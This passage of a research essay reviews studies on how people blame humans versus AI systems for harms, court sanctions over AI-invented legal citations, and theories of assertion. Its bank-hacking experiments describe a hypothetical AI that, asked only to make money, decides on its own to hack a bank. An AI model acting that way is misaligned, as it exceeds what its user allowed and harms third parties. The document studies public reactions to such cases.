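The taxi driver also received the more extreme judgments. The five facts and two kinds of agent made 64 combinations, and average blame ranged from 43 to 92 across them. The taxi driver had the four highest averages and four of the five lowest. Only about 40 people judged each combination, so the individual averages are rough, but other researchers have found a similar pattern.

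### Outcomes and intentions

Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about the actions of either humans or machines. Hidalgo summarizes the results in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Participants tended to think that a human had intended an outcome either a lot or hardly at all, while their ratings of machines' intentions clustered around a single value. They therefore excused humans more readily in accidents, and machines more readily when the act looked deliberate.

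A later experiment put numbers on the rule. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analysed the answers of 625 British participants, who read nine stories about "Alice". In one, Alice digs through a grave that nobody knew was there. In another, Alice is hired to write song lyrics and plagiarizes them. Some participants read that Alice was human and others that Alice was a machine. They rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was, and the researchers fitted an equation to the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

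- For a human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- For a machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

Harm counts for more in the machine's equation and intention for more in the human's. To see what this would imply for Harbour Books, suppose people rate the harm at 0.6. An honest mix-up might score 0.1 for intention and a deliberate smear 0.9. The last two rows use separate equations for machines that the researchers described as more or less able to plan and act:

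| Predicted wrongness | Honest mix-up | Deliberate smear |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Machine (all descriptions) | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Machine described as able to plan and act | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Machine described as unable to | 0.45 | 0.63 |

On these figures, people would judge the machine more harshly for the mix-up and the human more harshly for the smear. But Hidalgo's rule is too strong, because intention also matters a good deal for machines, raising the machine's score from 0.43 to 0.68.

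The equations also leave much of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. The human one explains about half of it, and the machine one only about a quarter. The same participants rated wrongness, harm and intention, so someone who already thought an action was wrong may have rated it more harmful for that reason. Rating how wrong an action was is also not quite the same as rating how much Alice is to blame for it.

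### Outrage at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) seems to find the opposite of what Hidalgo's rule suggests. In the main experiment, 770 people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because female applicants had received low ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and half that an algorithm had. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm.

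Participants also rated the specialist as more prejudiced than the algorithm (75 against 59), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. The first 240 participants showed no significant gap in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after seeing a result can produce false positives, but the researchers registered the extension publicly, and five further studies, some on race or age discrimination, also found less outrage at the algorithm.

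The two sets of findings are compatible. When a man rates women lower than men, people suspect that he dislikes women, so the act looks deliberate. They don't suspect malice when someone disturbs a grave that he didn't know was there. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that people judge machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfairness, and attributes the harsher judgment of unfair humans mostly to intention.

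Ignorance of algorithms doesn't seem to explain the outrage gap. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, Bigman and colleagues found that the gap was larger for people who said they knew more about AI.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports a result that is harder to fit in. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman is an author of both works, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories. If people do sometimes see algorithms as more prejudiced than humans, the suspicion of malice that explains the outrage gap could also reverse it.

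### Giving the machine a mind

Psychologists often divide perceived mind into *agency*, the ability to plan and act, and *experience*, the ability to feel. The last two rows of the table above show the effect of agency. When Zhang and colleagues described the machine as able to plan and act, people judged it more as they would a human, and the average distance between the two equations fell from 0.068 to 0.030. Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect.

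Emotional reactions may follow the opposite pattern. Qin and colleagues found that human errors upset people more than AI errors did, but that this gap was smaller among people who credited AI with more experience, meaning the capacity to feel. Perceived agency made no significant difference to the gap. Perhaps people must think a machine can plan before they judge it as they would a person, and must think it can feel before its errors upset them as much as a person's would. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing two studies that used different errors and questions.

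*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether giving an AI system a personality changes how people divide the blame. In the experiment, 163 people read about a program that decided which medical workers got vaccinated first, or that censored important news. Some were told only that it was an AI system, while others were told that it was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. The description raised participants' ratings of the AI system's fault from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Ratings for the company and the programmer were between 5.6 and 6.1, and the description did not significantly change them.

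In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility after an AI system showed a violent video to a small child. A human-like description raised the AI system's share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. This is weak evidence that companies can escape blame by making their products seem human. The shares had to add up to 100%, so a rise for one party meant a fall for another, and the company's blame did not fall when people could rate each party freely. Both changes were also significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant in the usual two-tailed test.

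People don't always condemn a machine more when it seems to have more of a mind. Bigman and colleagues described one hiring algorithm as "just like a human being", with its own tastes, and another as a mathematical tool. People thought the human-like one was more prejudiced (60 against 46) but were no more outraged by it.

How much of a mind people see in a machine may also depend partly on how they judge it morally. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Kuester) found that people attributed less of a mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. A correlation between perceived mind and blame therefore can't show which came first.

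### When a person is also at fault

Most of these stories have one obvious culprit. Real accidents often have several, and another person's mistake can change how people judge the machine's.

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a standby driver, either of which can be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. People put most of the blame on the standby driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to step in, so both make a mistake. When both erred, the human's blame score was about 17 points out of 100 higher than the machine's in the first two studies,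 which had 786 and 382 participants.

Much of the gap came from leniency toward the machine. When machines filled both roles, the machine's score was 68. A machine main driver with a human on standby scored 57, and a machine on standby behind a human scored 53, although the drivers' behavior was the same in all three stories. (These scores average blame with causal responsibility, and the car with the company that designed it.)

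The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. It fell to 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. In the largest study, with 2,000 people, it was 2.6 points.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, report no such leniency. In three studies of driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 people in all, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine. The third study found that more blame for one party meant less for the other, again regardless of which was human. The human and the machine acted independently in these studies, whereas Awad's human and machine drivers shared control of one car. People may expect a human who shares control with a machine to be in charge. The studies may also have missed a small difference, since 628 people could easily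 be too few to detect a gap of 2.6 points.

Then there are the experiments on a bank hack in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. The first, in which participants blamed an AI system far more than its user, sounds like evidence that people are harder on machines. But the AI system had decided to hack a bank, while the user had merely asked it to make money quickly. Later experiments included a version in which the user ordered the hack, and versions in which the AI system gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. This makes it possible to compare a human and an AI system in the same role:

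| Average blame (0 to 100) | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked only for money and decides to hack | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI system in every role, by 20 to 40 points. The participants who read the swapped stories were recruited separately, so this is not a strict randomised comparison, but the differences are large. Participants saw following orders as a fairly good excuse for the AI system but as no excuse for the human.

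The table also shows that comparing two parties within one story can be misleading. The AI system's 74 and the user's 50 show that people blame whoever chose the crime more than whoever made an innocent request, but we can't infer from them whether people are harder on machines. Someone who types "Harbour Books" into a search engine has also made an innocent request, so we might expect people to blame her very little for the false summary, at least until she repeats it to others.

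### The people behind the machine

People who blame a machine do not necessarily let its makers off. After the car crash, Stojilović and colleagues asked about everyone else involved:

| Average blame (0 to 100) | Taxi driver's crash | Self-driving car's crash |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 35 | 68 |
| Driving instructor | 21 | – |
| Manufacturer | – | 66 |
| Programmer | – | 71 |
| Injured driver of the other car | 21 | 26 |

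The car received about as much blame as the human driver, and the company, manufacturer and programmer were blamed nearly as much. Scores on this kind of scale don't have to add up to 100, and those for the car, company, manufacturer and programmer total nearly 280. A score of 73 for a machine therefore doesn't mean that it bears 73% of the blame. When Joo asked 180 people to divide 100% of the responsibility for incidents based on real AI failures, they assigned 8% to the AI system, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government.

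These participants blamed even the injured driver slightly more when the other car drove itself. Unlike the American mock jurors, they had read no explanation of the law that might account for this.

The bank-hacking experiments also involved the AI system's provider. In one version, the provider's security tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the provider released it anyway to beat its competitors. A user then ordered the hack. In the other, the provider had skipped the tests, and a user asked the system for money and left it unsupervised. Participants saw the provider as a major cause in both versions, and judged it much the same whether it had ignored the test results or skipped the tests.

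Adding the provider lowered the ratings of the user, clearly so in the version where he had only asked for money, but had little effect on the ratings of the AI system. Participants readily held a company responsible for something its product did autonomously. This is some evidence against the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which autonomous machines leave no human to hold responsible, at least as a prediction about what people will think.

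But the user's blame also fell when no new human entered the story. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 when the AI system was described as a single thing, even though he had done the same thing in both versions. It seems that simply naming more possible culprits can make a person look less guilty.

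The evidence is mixed on whether a company is blamed less for discrimination when it uses someone else's algorithm. Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at a hiring company before and after participants learned that it had discriminated. Before, people were more outraged if the company used an algorithm rather than a human specialist (24 against 11), because many disliked using algorithms for hiring. Outrage then rose less for the company with the algorithm, but it had started higher, so the difference afterward was not significant (65 against 60). In another study, participants who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm, rather than its employee, had improved gender equality. In the last of the eight studies, people were less likely to find the company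 legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

A company's reputation can affect how people judge its algorithm's mistakes, even when the algorithm does exactly the same thing. People were about as outraged by a biased algorithm from a company known for mistreating women as by a biased human. They were clearly less outraged when the same behavior came from an algorithm built by a women-led company with equal pay.

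Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that institutions should treat public blame of AI as a clue to what went wrong. In their view, an AI system can't be responsible, but complaints about it can point to people who are. "I don't know how it works" suggests poor transparency, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an organisation has given the AI too much authority. Complaints that the AI is unethical suggest that it has broken a norm people care about.

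This is sensible advice for someone deciding where to start an investigation, but public blame looks much less reliable as a guide to who was at fault. If describing an AI system as two parts can reduce the blame on its user by 20 points, people's reactions depend partly on how the system is described. A provider has some control over that description when it talks to the press about its product.

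### Sorting the conflicting results

Some of the disagreement comes from lumping together studies that asked about different things:

| Study | Harm | What people judged | Who fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | mild or severe errors | negative emotion | human |
| Bigman and colleagues | discrimination | outrage | human |
| Surdel and colleagues | discrimination | sexist motive | machine |
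| Zhang and colleagues | mixed | wrongness | machine for accidents, human for deliberate acts |
| Stojilović and colleagues | car crash | blame | machine at first, then neither |
| Awad and colleagues | fatal car crash | blame and cause | human, if both erred |
| Meier and colleagues | driving, medical, military | blame and cause | neither |
| *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* | bank hacking | blame | human, in the same role |

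The most consistent finding is that people get angrier at humans than at machines, at least when the question is about the act itself rather than the company behind it. The evidence on causation is less consistent. In the crash study, participants were almost equally confident that the taxi driver (68) and the self-driving car (66) had caused the crash. In the bank hack, a human who decided to hack scored 93 as a cause and an AI system scored 80.

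Blame varies more, and there is very little evidence on punishment. The Norwegian employees' desire to fire the biased human did not differ significantly in strength from their desire to discard the biased algorithm, so people can evidently be less angry at a machine and still want to get rid of it. Their views on whether the company should apologise did not differ significantly between the two cases either.

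Sorting by type of harm also largely removes the apparent conflict between Hidalgo's findings on accidents and Bigman's on discrimination, because people suspect a bad motive behind discrimination but not behind accidents. But it doesn't settle who gets more blame for car crashes. Stojilović and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results, including one in which self-driving cars drew more blame than human drivers in five of six scenarios. The exception was a car that passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of it. That study's researchers argued that a human driver had less of an excuse because he should have expected people near a bus. A bookseller who confuses Harbour Books with Harbour Listings might likewise get more blame than software that makes the same mistake.

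Who else is available to blame explains part of the remaining differences. In Awad's crashes, people were more lenient toward the machine when it had a human co-driver. But a human culprit doesn't always take blame away from a machine. Adding a careless provider to the bank hack made people more lenient toward the human user and left the AI system's ratings almost unchanged. Sorting the studies this way also doesn't explain why one set found that algorithms seem less sexist than humans and another found the opposite.

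### False statements

Hardly any of this research is about false statements. The machines in these experiments crash cars, reject job applicants, hack banks and allocate vaccines. The closest case is one of Joo's five scenarios, based on a real incident, in which photo software labels a man's African American friends as gorillas. The label is a false and degrading claim about particular people, but Joo analysed the scenario together with the other four, and no participants read about a human applying the same label.

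Results about crashes may not carry over to false claims. A car injures a pedestrian whatever anyone believes, but a false claim usually does harm because someone believes it and acts on it. The customer who cancels her order therefore helps cause the harm, and people may think she should have checked the claim. Someone who hasn't read the law firm's page may also blame the firm. Responsibility for a claim can also depend on whether the speaker asserted it or only relayed it, a distinction that has no equivalent in a car crash.

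The existing results suggest that people will judge the AI summary more harshly than the colleague if the false claim looks like an honest mix-up, but will judge the colleague more harshly if she had a motive to harm Harbour Books. A label experiment could test this by varying the speaker and the motive separately, then asking about anger, cause, blame and punishment in separate questions. It should also let people rate the blame of the provider and the law firm without making all the ratings add up to 100%. With a fixed total, any blame given to those two would reduce the machine's share and look like forgiveness.

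## When a person passes on a machine's error

Suppose a journalist writing about booksellers searches for Harbour Books and copies the sentence "Harbour Books is known for billing fraud" from the AI summary into her article. The software confused Harbour Books with another company, but the newspaper's readers see only her name above the claim. Few of them would accept "the search engine told me" as a defence.

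The journalist has asserted the claim, because she presented it as true and named no source. She could also have checked it in a few minutes by reading the law firm's page, which the summary linked to. If she gets it wrong, her editor can discipline her and Harbour Books can sue her.

These conditions don't always occur together. An employee who must approve 400 machine-written letters in an eight-hour day signs them all, and his employer can fire him over any of them, but he has 72 seconds to check each one.

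### Sharing a mistake with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank and made a mistake. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

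| The team's mistake | Employee | Responsibility with AI partner | With human partner | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | the participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information (study 2) | someone else | about 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans customers couldn't repay (study 3) | the participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
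| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | the participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

In every version, people held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified records.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is that people see AI as lacking autonomy, meaning the freedom to choose what to do. Participants in the second study rated which team member had more autonomy, and the employee scored about 71 next to an AI system and 53 next to another human. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point gap in responsibility, or a bit under half. People also saw much less of a mind in the AI system than in a human partner, but the researchers found that neither this nor a feeling that AI threatened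 their worth at work accounted for the effect. So participants may have reasoned that the software did what someone had set it up to do, while the employee could have questioned it.

The evidence for autonomy as the cause is only moderate. Participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to match that division. A better test would vary how much authority the bank had given the AI system. The researchers also did not preregister their plans.

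The sliders may explain part of the effect. They covered only two parties, so people couldn't blame the bank or the company that built the software. Anyone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything had to assign all the responsibility to the employee. The spread of the answers fits this explanation. In the story about falsified records, the standard deviation was 11 with a human partner and 23 with an AI partner, so people mostly stayed near an even split between two humans but disagreed widely about a human and a machine. An average of 65 could include a sizeable group who put nearly all the responsibility on the human.

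The journalist's case also differs from these stories because everyone knows where her error came from. Experiments on doctors are closer to her case because they specify what the machine got right or wrong.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

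| What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it does so | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

In the second and third rows, the radiologist and the machine made the same error. By itself, this lowered the share against the radiologist by only about 6 points, whereas contradicting a machine that was right raised it by almost 19. On these figures, using AI can hurt a radiologist in court more than it can help.

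The excuse worked much better when jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it calls clear that are not clear. Knowing that the AI also misses bleeds may have persuaded jurors that a competent reader could miss this one. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling jurors about the AI's errors also made them more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it.

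The same group published a follow-up in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. Only 53% did when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. That is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, although the two studies asked slightly different questions. Participants were evidently judging the radiologist's care as well as the accuracy of the answer.

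Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will learn not to disagree with AI. Patients would then go through follow-up scans and tests they don't need.

In an earlier experiment on treatment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's choice always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that choice. Higher scores mean a lower risk of liability.

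Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide such cases.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
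|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | the larger dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger | the same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger | the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the doctors who had acted on the machine's bad advice (first and third rows) as the most reasonable. In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. By 2023, agreeing with the AI raised Americans' ratings by just 0.42 points. Some of that fall may come from a different survey panel and a slightly different question, and even the newer answers are about three years old.

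These results and those of Nyilasy and colleagues can both hold because the studies make different comparisons. The medical studies compare following a machine with ignoring it, while the bank studies compare a machine partner with a human one. A doctor who repeats a machine's error could be judged less harshly than one who overrules a correct machine, but more harshly than one who repeats a colleague's error. None of the medical studies included a human adviser, so the comparison with a colleague's error is untested.

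### Lawyers who file invented cases

Mock jurors have to work out for themselves what a doctor owed the patient, but lawyers in American federal courts have a written rule. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Richmond (2025) quotes, requires at least one attorney to sign every filing. By presenting a filing to the court, a lawyer affirms, among other things, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, as LawNext (2025) explains.

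The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for their later false statements as well as the original error.

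Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of such decisions from around the world. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The total includes decisions that ended in a warning rather than a sanction. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline, and says there are not "that many cases, all things considered."

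The usual penalty is modest. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 27% recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 20% recorded a professional sanction. The largest sum was $110,204, in an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. These sums include both fines and payments toward the other side's legal costs. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure in the country.

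Courts also look at how the lawyer behaves once someone notices the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that her sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It too said that disclosing the AI use and apologising might have reduced the penalty.

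Using a reputable tool is not a defence either. In an April 2026 case, the Sixth Circuit said that the risk of errors remained even though the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product from the legal research service Westlaw. A British prosecutor recently made a mistake very similar to the journalist's. In the High Court, she cited an imaginary precedent, which the Guardian understands came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

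### Relying on a junior colleague instead

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before ChatGPT. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a signing attorney "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate" to check that a filing is sound. Two years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to clients who sign filings themselves, and called their responsibility "personal" and "nondelegable", meaning they can't hand it to someone else. Formally, then, a lawyer who files a case invented by a junior colleague is in the same position as one who files a case invented by a chatbot.

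Judges can be more lenient toward lawyers who relied on a person than toward those who relied on a machine. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), three lawyers were responsible for a filing with AI-invented cases. The judge fined the one who had used the AI $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined the other two, who had relied on their colleague, $1,000 each. One of them had played no part in preparing the document. Mondaq reports that the judge held that "blind reliance on another attorney" can violate Rule 11, but he evidently thought it less serious than blind reliance on a machine. He may also have punished the lawyer who used the AI more because that lawyer, as the drafter, was best placed to catch the error.

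In a Delaware case, a judge found three lawyers in breach and fined two of them $3,000. The judge did not fine the third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Supervisors get less sympathy. A senior New York lawyer relied on a memorandum containing AI-invented cases, then fired the new lawyer who had written it under her supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania sanctioned the senior lawyer, noting that she had not explained why she failed to read the cases or why she had not treated the mistake as a lesson for the new lawyer. In Colorado, a lawyer who falsely blamed an intern for AI-invented cases was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

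All these colleagues had used AI or passed on its output. If a junior had invented a case without AI, the same question would arise under the 1989 rule, but the junior would probably get more of the blame, because inventing a case looks like deliberate fraud.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish objects to how blame falls on the last human in an automated system. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

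The bank experiments give this objection some support. Participants assigned extra responsibility to an employee even though nothing suggested he had made the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues see an advantage in this if it ensures that somebody takes responsibility, but they also warn of unfair blame and of organisations drawing the wrong lessons from errors that come from the system.

A lawyer who signs a brief accepts a duty to check it, so the judge is entitled to assume that someone has looked up the cases. If a lawyer could excuse a false citation by saying that software wrote it, the judge and the opposing lawyers could not rely on the signature and would have to look up every citation themselves. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer can make an honest mistake without violating it.

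This reply is right when the person had the time, the information and the authority to stop the error. Lawyers who file invented cases nearly always had all three. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, runs a free tool that finds the case behind a citation, so anyone can quickly check whether it exists. Hicks points out that other errors take more work to find. Someone has to read a real case carefully to discover that it doesn't support the argument. It's fair to expect lawyers to do that, but people representing themselves may not know how.

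A radiologist is in a harder position because no database can confirm whether a particular scan shows a bleed. It seems fair to require a careful reading but not a correct answer. Many mock jurors apparently agreed, since they excused the radiologist who had read the scan twice.

The objection holds for the employee with 400 letters. He can't check them properly in 72 seconds each, and the person who set the quota knows it. His signature is a formality, and punishing him would leave the quota in place for whoever replaces him. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations state who may override an AI system and keep records of what it recommended. These steps would at least make it possible to see whether the employee had any real choice.

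Others can share responsibility for the error even when the signer deserves the penalty. American judges have been fining lawyers over invented cases since 2023, yet Vaquill counted 14 entries involving American lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. AI use was also growing, so the fines may still have prevented some errors. But if Charlotin is right that better tools explain the recent decline, the companies that build them had considerable control over the problem.

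The journalist's position is much closer to the lawyers' than to that of the employee with the letters, because she could have clicked the link or left the sentence out. That would be different if her newspaper had dismissed its fact-checkers and told her to produce forty AI-assisted articles a day.

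## What separates asserting a claim from relaying it

The journalist could also have attributed the sentence to a source: "According to a law firm, Harbour Books is known for billing fraud." That would still have been wrong, because the firm had accused a different company. But she would have been making a false claim about what the firm wrote, and leaving the firm to defend the accusation itself.

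### What a speaker takes on

The American philosopher Charles Peirce observed in 1902 that people can state a sentence without asserting it, and that asserting it also means taking responsibility for it. An actor, for example, can accuse a bookshop of fraud on stage without asserting anything. Philosophers call theories of assertion based on this responsibility *commitment accounts*.

The best-known account of assertion is Robert Brandom's. Hansen's *Extending Pagin's Gambit* presents the philosopher Peter Pagin's reading of it, in which someone who asserts that the sky is blue takes responsibility for justifying the claim and invites everyone who hears it to rely on her authority. So when the colleague says over lunch that Harbour Books is known for billing fraud, anyone at the table may ask "How do you know?", and she owes them an answer. People who repeat her claim can refer the same question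 to her. If she had said "A law firm says so", she could have referred the question to the firm.

Accounts differ on whether good evidence is enough to meet the obligation a speaker takes on by asserting a claim. On Brandom's account, a colleague who asserts something false can still meet it by producing excellent evidence. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* defends a stricter view, in which the speaker must ensure that the claim is true, so the colleague would have failed however good her evidence was. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides the commitment into two parts: the speaker becomes open to criticism if the claim is false, and she has to defend it if challenged.

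Pagin objects that asserting must involve more than this, because someone could formally accept responsibility for a claim without making it. A newspaper editor does something similar by taking responsibility for every reader's letter the paper prints. Marsili answers that the speaker must take on the commitment by explicitly presenting the claim as true. This requirement also excludes hints. "I'd check the invoice if I were you" may do as much damage as an accusation, but it doesn't assert that Harbour Books did anything wrong.

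### Four rules for proper assertion

When is it proper to take on this commitment? Kneer and Marsili (2025), in *The Truth about Assertion and Retraction*, sort the main proposals into four rules, which two kinds of claim are enough to tell apart:

| Assert a claim only if... | Well supported, but false | Believed on a hunch, but true |
|---|---|---|
| you know it | improper | improper |
| it is true | improper | proper |
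| you have good reason to believe it | proper | improper |
| you believe it | proper | proper |

If the law firm's page really had accused Harbour Books, and the normally careful firm had been mistaken, a colleague who repeated the accusation as her own claim would have broken the knowledge and truth rules but not the other two. In the original mix-up she had misread the page, so her reason for believing the accusation was poor, and the belief rule is the only one she clearly followed.

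Timothy Williamson, who defends the knowledge rule, points out that people often respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", as if the speaker had claimed to know. In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel (2018) report Igor Douven's reply that people ask this to get the speaker's reasons, so a speaker who gives good reasons has fully answered the question. Since both rules fit the way people talk, philosophers turned to experiments.

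### Maria's missing watch

In 2013 the philosopher John Turri wrote a story about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory is right, and others read that it is wrong. They then judged whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch.

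In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri repeated the experiment with 210 people. When the inventory was right, 93% said Maria should make the assertion. When it was wrong, only 19% did, although she had the same evidence. This seems to strongly support a rule that assertions must be true.

But the readers knew something that Maria didn't, and "should" has two meanings. It can refer to what a person is allowed to do, or to what would achieve her aim. Someone who knows that a bridge is closed can say that an approaching driver should turn around, without thinking that the driver is breaking any rule. Reuter and Brössel therefore varied the question in an experiment with 213 people. They also removed the remark that Maria knows her records are imperfect, which might suggest that she ought to have checked. These are the shares who approved of the false statement:

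| Question | Maria knows her records can be wrong | No mention of this |
|---|---|---|
| Should Maria tell her guest...? | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| Was Maria permitted to tell her guest...? | 76.9% | 87.8% |

Turri replied that Reuter and Brössel had changed more of the story than they acknowledged. In their version, for instance, Maria has already spoken when the question is asked. Deleting only the remark about imperfect records from his own text made no difference. This is a good objection to the comparison between the columns, but a much weaker one to the jump from 18.5% to 76.9%, because both of those groups read the same story.

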